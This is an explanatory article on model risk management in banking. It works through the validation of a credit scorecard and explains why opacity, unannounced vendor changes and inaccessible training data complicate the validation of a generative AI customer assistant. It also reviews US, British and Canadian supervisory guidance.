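# Model risk management for generative AI: benchmarking, sensitivity analysis, and testing for bias and toxic content

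## How model risk management works for conventional models

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or used wrongly. Model risk management is the set of policies, tests and controls a firm uses to find, limit and track that risk. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth, how much capital to hold against losses and which payments look like money laundering. Model risk management developed around models that take in numbers and produce numbers. It is poorly suited to generative AI models, which produce text, images or code, and several of the usual checks yield no result for such models.

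### Terms and roles

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes a spreadsheet that adds up fees and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

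Harm can come about in two ways. The model may contain an error, anywhere from the choice of sample to the computer code. Or the model may be sound and the bank may use it for something it was never built to do, such as scoring self-employed applicants with a model built on salaried ones. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers both. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.)

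A bank should look harder for either problem when the model is more material, meaning that more depends on its output. The 2026 guidance bases materiality on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, and on purpose. A model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks as riskier than one that does not. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than keep it on a list and check occasionally whether it has become material.

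The central activity is validation, in which people independent of the model's developers review whether it works for its intended use. Developers choose the data and the method, build the model, test it and document what they did. The business unit that uses the model owns it and answers for its performance. Validators then look for flaws in the model. Internal auditors check that validation happened on time, that the validators had the skill and standing to do it properly, and that the bank's list of models is complete, but they do not repeat the validation.

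The Federal Reserve and OCC want models to face "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. For example, validators have the wrong incentives if their bonuses depend on the launch date, and too little influence if nobody has to act on their findings. Separate reporting lines help, but the two agencies wanted independence judged by actions and outcomes. A record of models that the bank changed after validation is good evidence of independence.

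### From the 2011 guidance to its replacement

Before 2011, the US agencies had written mainly about validation. Their guidance of April 2011 also covered model development, use and governance. The Federal Reserve circulated it as SR 11-7, and many practitioners still call it that. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017. In 2021, the OCC added a handbook for its examiners, *Model Risk Management*.

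On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance still divides validation into the same three parts but is shorter and looser. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks can now decide how often to review their models, instead of reviewing each one at least once a year as the 2011 text called for. The agencies will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative AI. The 2011 text still describes the tests in more detail.

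### A scorecard under validation

A credit scorecard is about the simplest model that goes through the whole process. The one here is invented, as are all its figures. A bank wants to decide credit card applications from three facts about the applicant. Its developers take past customers, mark each as having defaulted or not within twelve months, and fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the odds of repayment from a weighted sum of the inputs:

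ln(odds) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃, where odds = probability of repayment ÷ probability of default

They then convert the odds into points, which are easier to work with. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, has a worked example in which 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 further points double the odds. That gives

score = 487.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

and, for the invented bank, this table:

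| Input | Low risk | Middle | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments in past year | none: 220 | one: 180 | two or more: 140 |
| Share of existing card limits in use | under 30%: 200 | 30–70%: 180 | over 70%: 150 |
| Years with current employer | over 5: 195 | 2–5: 180 | under 2: 165 |

An applicant with no missed payments, 69% of her limits in use and three years in her job scores 220 + 180 + 180 = 580. That is 20 points below 600, so the odds against default are 25 to 1 and the probability of default is 1/26, or 3.8%. The bank accepts anyone who scores 560 or more, which corresponds to a default probability of at most 7.4%.

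The first part of validation, conceptual soundness, examines the design, the assumptions and the data. Validators check whether the law allows each input, whether the points run in a sensible direction and, most importantly, whether the past customers resemble the future ones. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its credit card examination manual, puts the usual minimum sample at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Because the bank never lent to the rejected applicants, the developers have to infer how they would have repaid. If every customer in the sample applied in a branch but the bank will sell the new card only online, the validators can object before anyone has defaulted.

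Outcomes analysis, the second part, compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which validators set forecasts against results from a period that the developers did not use. Say the bank opened 2,000 accounts with scores between 570 and 590, and the scorecard put their average default probability at 4%. A year later it should find about 80 defaults. It finds 104. To judge whether that is bad luck, validators can use the binomial test, which Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, write as a threshold for the observed default rate:

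p* ≈ PD + Φ⁻¹(q) × √(PD(1 − PD)/n)

Here PD is the predicted default probability, n is the number of borrowers, and Φ⁻¹(q) is a multiplier that equals 1.645 at 95% confidence. For the invented accounts, p* is 4.7%, or about 94 defaults. With 104 defaults, the scorecard fails, and the validators have to find out why.

Even with a clear forecast and a clear result, this test can mislead. It assumes that defaults are independent, but a recession makes many borrowers default at once, so good models fail too often. Casellina and colleagues applied the test to small-business loans at 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. Models failed for 16.7% of the lending by value. When the researchers allowed for defaults that cluster across borrowers and years, the figure fell to about 3%, so most of the apparent failures came from the test's assumption. The result also depends on sample size. A model that predicts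 a default rate of 0.83% when the observed rate is 0.92% passes with 3,000 borrowers but fails with 50,000, although the error is the same and probably too small to matter.

Ongoing monitoring, the third part, consists of repeated checks after approval that the model still performs as expected. A back-test on new accounts takes a year, and the bank wants some warning sooner. One early sign is a change in the applicants themselves. The usual measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band when the developers built the model (qⱼ) with the share now (Pⱼ):

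PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

Suppose a lender groups applicants by how much of their card limits they use. The low, middle and high bands once held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants, and now hold 35%, 30% and 35%. The population stability index is 0.0535 + 0 + 0.0839, or 0.137. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that these cut-offs ignore the sample size and the number of bands. The index also doesn't measure whether people in a given band have become more likely to default, so a value of 0.137 is little more than a reason to look further.

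Validators also track overrides, the cases in which staff overrule the model. If loan officers often overrule the scorecard and turn out to be right, the scorecard probably needs rebuilding.

### Benchmarking and sensitivity analysis on the scorecard

Validators use two further tools in all three parts. Benchmarking compares the model with an alternative model or method for the same job. For a scorecard, the obvious benchmark is a credit bureau's score. The validators put 10,000 applications through both and get different decisions on 700, including 500 that the bank's scorecard would accept and the bureau score would reject. They check the files and find that most of the 500 applicants have large loans elsewhere, which the scorecard has no input for.

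A difference between the two predictions does not prove the scorecard wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. The FDIC tells its examiners to ask whether the bank has investigated where the differences come from. Benchmarking is faster than back-testing because the bank doesn't have to wait for defaults. However, two models built on similar data can share a mistake, and the 2011 guidance warned banks against taking false comfort from a close match.

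Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when someone changes an input or a setting in a controlled way. If the applicant with 580 points goes from using 69% of her card limits to using 71%, she moves into a worse band and loses 30 points. Her estimated default probability rises from 3.8% to 10.2%, and the bank turns her down. The change in her finances is too small to justify that result, which is caused by the width of the bands. The bank could narrow them, or send applicants near the cut-off to a human underwriter.

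The validators can also test every combination of inputs. The scorecard has three inputs with three bands each, which makes 27 combinations, so a table of all its outputs fits on one page.

Few bank models are that small, and many come from vendors who don't share the code. In those cases, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, since both need only the model's inputs and outputs.

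### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. To train the model, developers run it on a very large body of text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make that token more probable. They then train it further on sample answers and ratings of answers so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing the text.

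To produce an answer, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how far it favours the likeliest token. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of drawing it at temperature T is

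pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a sentence so far reads "The late fee can be", and three candidates for the next word, "refunded", "waived" and "charged", have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. (Real models choose among many thousands of tokens.) The temperature changes the odds like this:

| Temperature | refunded | waived | charged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
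| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At any of these settings, the same question can produce different answers each time it is asked. Usually only the wording differs, but "charged" would change the meaning of the sentence. A bank that wants repeatable tests might plan to set the temperature close to zero, but some developers no longer allow this. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the setting.

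A firm that buys such a model can steer it without changing its parameters by adding text before the user's question. Some of that text gives instructions, such as to answer politely or discuss only the bank's own products. The rest may be documents. In a method called retrieval, a search program looks for relevant passages and inserts them, so that the model works from the bank's current rules as well as what it learned in training. The inserted passages make tokens that agree with them more probable but do not guarantee agreement.

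### The customer assistant

The running example for generative AI is a customer assistant at an invented bank, and all its figures are invented too. The assistant answers about 40,000 written questions a month about credit cards and mortgages. It uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that the bank rents from a vendor and cannot inspect. The bank supplies everything else: two pages of instructions, a library of 1,200 policy documents and a program that searches them, guardrails (filters that block or rewrite text going in or out), and staff who take over when a customer asks for a person or a filter blocks a reply. The model and these parts together make up the application. The assistant may explain rules and fees, but it may not approve credit or recommend a particular mortgage.

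A customer writes that she was in hospital and paid her card bill two days late, and asks whether she will have to pay a fee. A guardrail checks her message. The search program finds five passages, including one that sets a late fee of $30 and another that lets staff waive it once in twelve months on request. The software combines the instructions, the passages and her question into one text and sends it to the foundation model, which generates a reply of about 80 words, one token at a time. A second guardrail checks the reply, and she reads it a few seconds after asking. If the reply leaves out the waiver, she will probably pay $30 she could have avoided, and nobody at the bank will learn of the omission.

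## Why opacity, changing models and vast training data defeat the usual checks

The bank's validators checked the scorecard by reading the model's design, examining the data behind it and comparing its outputs with results. These checks are harder to use to catch an assistant's reply that leaves out the fee waiver. The vendor of the assistant's foundation model doesn't share the design or the data, and it can change the model after the bank has approved it. Comparing outputs with results is also difficult because the customer's question has many acceptable answers.

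US regulators anticipated much of this before banks had assistants of this kind. In March 2021, the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, CFPB (which oversees consumer finance) and NCUA (which oversees credit unions) published their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They identified explainability, data usage and dynamic updating as areas where AI may be particularly hard to manage. Explainability, as they used the term, is how a system uses its inputs to produce its outputs, both in general and in a single case. Dynamic updating is the capacity of some systems to change on their own, sometimes with no human involved. The agencies also thought many of AI's risks were not unique to it.

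### Opacity and the review of design

Validators judge conceptual soundness largely by reading a model. The scorecard consists of nine point values, and a validator can see from them that missed payments lower the score. A foundation model has billions of parameters, none of them labelled "late fees", and reading them all would not show a validator whether the assistant will mention the waiver.

A bank that uses a vendor's model doesn't get a list of its training data. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methodology, but they still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design and development data. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, and a bank that tried to follow it anyway would still lack that list.

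For opaque models with ordinary numerical inputs, banks use explanation methods, which estimate from the outside how much each input contributed to an output. One of the most common is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It credits input i with the average change in the output when i joins each possible subset S of the other inputs:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

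Here n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. An invented loan model has two inputs, the loan amount and the monthly repayment, and its average predicted default probability is 4%. For one applicant, the prediction is 6% given only the amount, 7% given only the repayment and 10% given both. The amount contributes ½(6 − 4) + ½(10 − 7) = 2.5 percentage points and the repayment contributes 3.5. Together they make up the 6 points by which the applicant's prediction exceeds the average.

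The problem is how the software calculates the 6%. It usually keeps her loan amount and fills in the repayment from other borrowers, as if the two were unrelated. This creates some made-up borrowers who owe $40,000 and repay $50 a month. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's predictions for them mean little, but they still go into the average. Two other common methods have the same weakness. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's outputs around a single case, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies.

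In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, told firms that inputs in large data sets are rarely unrelated, and that all three methods are therefore likely to mislead a firm about which inputs matter (*Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025). One of the PRA's slides shows 16 rankings of inputs, from four explanation methods applied to four models. The input with the 35th-largest true effect came second or third in eight of them.

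Cickovic and Serafino (2026) published the research behind the slides the following June, in *Explainability in machine learning*. They created two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. In one, the inputs were unrelated. In the other, the median correlation between them was about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit data. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so they knew the correct ranking of the inputs. They fitted four kinds of model, applied four explanation methods and scored each resulting ranking from 1 (the correct order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Over 500 runs, scores were close to 1 when the inputs were unrelated. When the inputs were correlated, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero.

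Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the formula that generated the data rather than with what each model had learned from it, so part of the error may lie in the models. This doesn't help a validator, who can't separate the model's error from the ranking's and has one data set instead of 500. Some versions of SHAP allow for correlation, but the researchers consider them too resource-intensive and fragile for routine use. They see more promise in sorting inputs into related groups and explaining the groups, although defining the groups can be a research project in itself.

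Neither the slides nor the study deals with text, where such methods have further problems. Words in a sentence depend on each other far more than columns in a credit file do. If the software deletes "late" from the customer's message to test its effect, it changes her question. There are also too many inputs to test every combination. Her message, the instructions and the five passages might come to 3,000 tokens, which form 2³⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so any calculation can use only a tiny sample of them. And SHAP divides a number among the inputs, whereas the assistant returns 80 words. Validators could apply it to the probability of one word, such as "waived", if the vendor supplies probabilities, but a reply can explain the waiver without using that word. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025), also gives the lack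 of structured inputs and outputs as a reason generative models are hard to explain.

Validators can still change something and watch the result, as Cickovic and Serafino also recommend. For example, they can remove the waiver passage from the retrieved text and check that the waiver disappears from the replies. They can also read the parts of the application that the bank built. If the search program logs the passages it finds, a validator can tell whether a bad reply came from a failed search or from a model that did not use the right passage. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an unsigned trade article, rightly says that such evidence leaves a bank with more risk than it would have with its own model. The article recommends counting that extra risk in the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk its board has agreed to accept.

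### Changes after approval

Vendors normally deploy language models with fixed parameters. Generating a reply does not change them, so a chatbot does not learn from the people who talk to it, contrary to a common claim. A vendor may save conversations and train a later version on them, but that is a separate project that produces a new model.

Models that do learn continuously exist elsewhere in banking. The Bank Policy Institute (2021), a lobby group for large US banks, described marketing models that take in customers' responses in real time and adjust what they show next. The assistant's parameters don't move like that, but its behaviour can change in other ways:

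| What changes | Who changes it | How the bank finds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The foundation model | Vendor | From an announcement, or from its own tests |
| The vendor's own instructions and filters | Vendor | From an announcement, or from its own tests |
| The bank's instructions | Bank staff | From a log of edits, if it keeps one |
| The document library | Bank staff | From the library's records, though the people who update a fee table may not think of it as part of a model |
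| Stored memory: notes from a customer's earlier chats that the software adds to later ones | The application itself | From the stored notes, if it keeps and reviews them |

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that a vendor might change a model in service by training it further, storing its parameters with less precision so that it costs less to run, or replacing it with a smaller model that imitates the original.

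All of these changes undermine ongoing monitoring. Validators monitor the scorecard by holding the model fixed and looking for changes in the applicants, which is all that the population stability index measures. The assistant's replies can change even when customers' questions stay the same, and the bank is then using a different system from the one it approved.

Small changes also add up. Suppose the bank edits the assistant's instructions ten times in a year and each edit alters a random 2% of replies. No single edit looks material, but together they alter 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of the replies the validators approved. The PRA recommends that firms track minor changes together for this reason.

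As early as 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* that a vendor's model could behave quite differently after a short time under the same name. Vendors have since replaced the models tested in that study, but researchers designing ways to check which model a provider is really running still cite it, as in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026).

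*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a much larger measurement, covering 189 endpoints (addresses where a program can reach a model) at 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token and recorded the probabilities that came with it. A jump in the probabilities suggests that something has changed, even if the visible answers look the same. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and 7 providers. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

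Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The provider still decides how to run such a model, so a bank can't count on it staying the same. Suspected changes were infrequent, averaging no more than one per endpoint every 20 months. None has been confirmed, and a shift in probabilities doesn't show whether the replies got worse.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found a clear change in how strongly xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, endorsement scores on the Grok website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. Through the API, which other companies' software uses, the mean was 24.8 both times. The researchers infer that xAI had silently changed the website's configuration.

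This was one prompt on one model, but a validator who tested only through the API would have missed the change. One who checked only the consistency of the website's answers would have recorded an improvement, because their standard deviation fell from 30.6 to 2.0.

A bank can ask its vendor for a dated version of the model that stays available for an agreed period, and for notice before anything changes. It can also log its own edits and regularly put a fixed set of questions to the assistant, comparing the replies with those from the time of approval. This comparison can show that replies have changed, but not what the vendor did. Informa Connect treats a change to the prompt or the document library as a reason to validate again. The PRA suggests having an approved fallback model ready, and in extreme cases a kill switch, because performance may drop too fast to repair the model in time.

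### Training data nobody outside can review

The data review for a scorecard covers a few thousand accounts. A validator can trace a sample of them back to customer files and ask whether those customers resemble the people who will apply next year. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call testing the integrity of a foundation model's data "virtually impossible", because developers train such models on petabytes of it. One terabyte, a thousandth of a petabyte, holds roughly 170 billion words of plain English text. A validator who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 5,000 years to finish it.

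Software could process the training data if the bank had it, but vendors rarely share it. Even with full access, validators would struggle to decide what to look for, because the developers of a foundation model gather text for general use. There is no correct share of web pages about mortgages to check the data against.

This prevents a bank from reviewing the training data when it assesses conceptual soundness, and it weakens other checks that rely on that review, including the check for bias. A bank can leave a customer's sex out of a scorecard and then test whether another input is a proxy for it, but a foundation model has no separate column for sex that the bank could delete. The five agencies warned in 2021 that AI may repeat or even amplify bias in its training data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that generated text can be factually correct and still carry racial or gender bias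 from that data.

Tests on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training, are also less reliable for foundation models, because the bank cannot know whether its test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training text. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorisation. The PRA also points out that if a firm splits one unrepresentative data set into training and test parts, the test won't reveal that the data is unrepresentative, because both parts have the same flaw.

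The validators can instead check the data the bank controls. The 1,200 policy documents may be out of date or contradict one another, and the model uses them for every reply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software to find card numbers, social security numbers and email addresses that should not be in a bank's data. They also describe grouping texts by meaning before drawing a test sample, so that the sample includes rare kinds of question as well as common ones. If the bank writes new questions about unpublished internal documents, it can be fairly confident that the answers were not in the model's training data. These checks help to validate the application, but validators can infer almost nothing from them about what the foundation model learned before the bank rented it.

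### No single right answer

Outcomes analysis compares a prediction with a later event, as the scorecard's back-test did. The assistant makes no prediction about the customer who paid late, and no later event shows whether its reply was good. According to *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, a commentary in the trade publication Risk.net, validators assumed for two decades that defined inputs give a stable output, which they could compare with an assumed truth. That assumption fails for a language model because its answers vary and several of them may be right.

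Answers can also be wrong in different ways. Informa Connect separates replies that invent something from those that leave something out and those that vary too much between runs. An ordinary accuracy score does not capture all of these. For example, a reply that gives the late fee correctly but omits the waiver contains no false statement.

The bank does see some real outcomes, such as complaints and requests to speak to a person, but these are a poor substitute for defaults. A default shows up in the bank's accounts even if nobody reports it, while a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that the assistant has improved or that its mistakes have become more convincing.

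Back-testing still works for narrow tasks inside the application that have a right answer, such as recognizing that a question is about mortgages or giving the correct fee. For everything else, the validators need a written standard for a good reply and a person or program to apply it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that this takes either carefully designed measures or expensive human ratings.

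### Whether the existing principles are enough

Many people in the industry think none of this requires new principles. They argue that independent review, testing in proportion to materiality and monitoring after approval make sense for any model, so only the techniques have to change. The Bank Policy Institute told the agencies in 2021 that the 2011 guidance was "flexible enough to cover risks related to AI", including explainability, data quality and dynamic updating. Its members knew of no risk unique to AI that existing frameworks could not control.

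Google's *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), written with the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, makes the same case for generative AI. It urges regulators to prioritize testing and monitoring over explainability, and opposes requiring vendors to disclose model code. Google sells such models to banks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but others share its broader view. The US Treasury received 103 letters when it asked for comments in 2024. Jensen and Laxton's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2024) reports that respondents largely supported the existing laws and guidance, though these might need strengthening.

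The Bank Policy Institute later changed its position. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) reported that the institute called the 2011 guidance ill-suited to models whose outputs vary and blamed it for delays of up to nine months in approving AI tools. The institute wrote its earlier letter before ChatGPT existed, which may explain the shift. Both positions would also mean fewer requirements for its members. Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reported that senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed with the institute's call to repeal the guidance. The agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026 without settling the argument. The OCC described generative AI as too new and fast-moving to include and promised a separate request for information.

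The case for the old principles is strongest on opacity. Banks have long used vendor models they could not inspect, and the 2011 guidance already pointed them to sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Those tests provide weaker evidence for the assistant because customers can type anything. A bank can respond by limiting what the assistant is allowed to do, which is consistent with the principle of materiality. The lack of a single right answer doesn't require a new principle either. Validators still compare outputs with a standard, but the bank has to write it.

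The usual checks are harder to apply to models that change. A bank should validate a model again after a material change, but it can do this only if it knows about the change. Regular test questions will catch some unannounced changes and miss others, so the bank also needs a right to be notified, which has to come from a contract or a regulator.

The argument fails for training data because checking the data behind a model is itself one of the old principles, and no technique lets a bank check data it cannot obtain. Google's answer is documentation such as a model card, a structured summary of the essential facts about a model. Validators can read what the vendor chose to include, but they can't verify it against the data. Guidance for generative AI would therefore have to either require vendors to disclose more, or let banks skip this review for foundation models and specify what they should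 do instead. Leaving disclosure to negotiation would favour the largest banks, because smaller firms depend heavily on outside providers, as respondents told the Treasury.

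## What supervisors' guidance says about generative AI

US bank regulators' guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI. The regulators have not required vendors to disclose more about their foundation models or told banks what to do without that disclosure. British and Canadian supervisors do not exclude generative AI from their guidance, but they give little detail on how to test a system like the customer assistant.

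### The exclusion in the April 2026 guidance

In a footnote, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls for anything the guidance excludes. The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that flags suspicious payments.

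The boundary is harder to draw inside an application. The assistant's foundation model is generative, but its search program may use a statistical model to score each passage for relevance, and a guardrail may use another to estimate the probability that a reply is abusive. These two models produce quantitative estimates, not text, so they fit the agencies' definition. On a literal reading, the guidance covers these two small parts of the assistant but not the foundation model that writes its replies.

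The foundation model might fall outside the guidance even without the footnote. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes from 2011, and the definition still requires a quantitative estimate. A reply about late fees is not a quantitative estimate, although it is generated from numerical token probabilities.

The footnote leaves the decision to the bank, which may already have made it in its own model policy. Suppose that under the invented bank's policy, written in 2018, a model is any statistical system whose output staff or customers rely on. The assistant then needs validation even if the agencies' guidance excludes it, and internal auditors should report a breach if nobody validates it. The bank can change the policy, but it then has to decide which other controls to apply to the assistant.

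The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies can act only against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound" practices, and in 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule defining that phrase. According to *FinReg Focus*, a newsletter from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, examiners must use objective facts and explain their reasoning before they find a practice unsafe or issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank has to fix something. The rule also has a materiality threshold, which falls as risk rises.

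That threshold may be hard to reach with a chatbot. If the assistant leaves the fee waiver out of 400 replies a month and each omission costs a customer $30, customers lose $12,000 a month. That loss matters to them but is far too small to endanger the bank. Consumer-protection and fair-lending laws still apply to the replies, and probably give an examiner firmer grounds to object.

Parts of the guidance would suit generative AI well, and a bank is free to apply them to the assistant. The agencies accept that validators can't always evaluate a model's theory, and suggest benchmarking against other models as a more practical check. They also warn that several models can fail together if they depend on the same data or method. A bank that uses one vendor's foundation model for its assistant, complaint summaries and staff search tool has this risk, because one change by the vendor affects all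 three. The agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, if it limits the use or monitors the model more closely.

In April, the OCC promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally, as well as on generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and sets no standard. In mid-September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside federal model-risk guidance. Banks have reason not to expect quick results, since the agencies last asked for comments on AI in March 2021 and then took five years to revise the guidance.

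### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued its own bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, plus the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, rather than in the usual sense of machines that surpass human intelligence. A ten-year-old fraud model that uses machine learning would count. However, the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance applies to the rest. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document and had a human review it.

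The OCC's framework creates no obligations or expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), nevertheless treats the framework as a guide to what examiners may look at. Banks usually prepare answers to questions they know examiners may ask.

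The framework has 16 components, based mainly on the idea that controls should depend on the consequences of a system's failure rather than on its sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The customer assistant falls between these two in risk. It can't move money or approve credit, but customers act on its replies and no employee checks them first. If the bank let it waive late fees by itself, its risk classification should go up, even though the foundation model would be the same.

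The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Approving every output takes far more staff time. If an employee needed two minutes for each of the assistant's 40,000 monthly replies, approval would take about 1,330 hours a month, or the work of roughly nine full-time staff. Because customers expect the service to answer within seconds, the bank would almost certainly choose to monitor it instead.

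Morrison Foerster reports that certain model risk management principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring generative AI systems. Banks may adapt how extensively, how often and how independently they review these systems. The OCC's reasons for adapting reviews include a system's rate of change, variable outputs, and reliance on vendors or on continually updated models.

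These are much the same features that make the usual checks fail, so the OCC has identified the problem correctly, but it does not say how banks should adapt. If the vendor changes the foundation model every few months, one bank may conclude that it should test more often, and another that it would be wasting money on a full validation that will soon be out of date. The component on testing is similarly flexible, since the range, rigor, frequency and independence of tests depend on the materiality of the use.

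A bank may also document what a system is for, what data it can reach and when a person must review its work, before launch and after any material change. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. This is sensible advice for the assistant, because even if 97% of its replies are good, three in every 10,000 might wrongly tell a customer that she can skip a mortgage payment, which would be 12 customers a month.

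Almost every sentence in the framework uses "may" or "could", so two examiners can apply it quite differently. For example, the OCC tells examiners that a bank does not need a separate risk appetite for AI, but the framework's governance component includes the board setting one. An examiner could therefore question a bank whether or not it has set one.

### State examiners and the Treasury

The OCC supervises only banks with a federal charter. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. It covers generative AI.

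A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Its state examiner could therefore have a prepared list of questions about the assistant, while its federal examiner uses model risk guidance that does not cover the assistant.

In February 2026, the Treasury also issued an AI Lexicon and a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, the first two of six planned resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026). The two documents may help a small bank organize its work, but they do not determine what its federal supervisor will accept.

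### Britain, Canada and Singapore

In Britain, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which are mostly the larger banks. It does not exclude generative AI, and the PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs. The assistant's replies fit that definition far more easily than the American one. SS1/23 sets out what the PRA expects but is not law. A named senior manager has to be responsible for each bank's model risk framework.

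Under SS1/23, the PRA expects a bank that uses a vendor model to satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data is relevant, and monitor the model using the bank's own results. A bank that rents a foundation model can monitor it but can't check whether the training data is relevant. SS1/23 therefore covers generative AI but doesn't resolve how a bank can meet the expectation about data.

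SS1/23 also covers dynamic recalibration, which is a change to a model's parameters or behaviour after approval without a new development project. The idea comes from models that update themselves as new data arrives, so it fits poorly with unannounced changes by a vendor. The PRA gave firms practical advice on changing models at its October 2025 roundtable, but the roundtable slides don't amend SS1/23.

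In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the Bank of England (which includes the PRA), the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for waiting to see how AI develops. The committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, for guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI.

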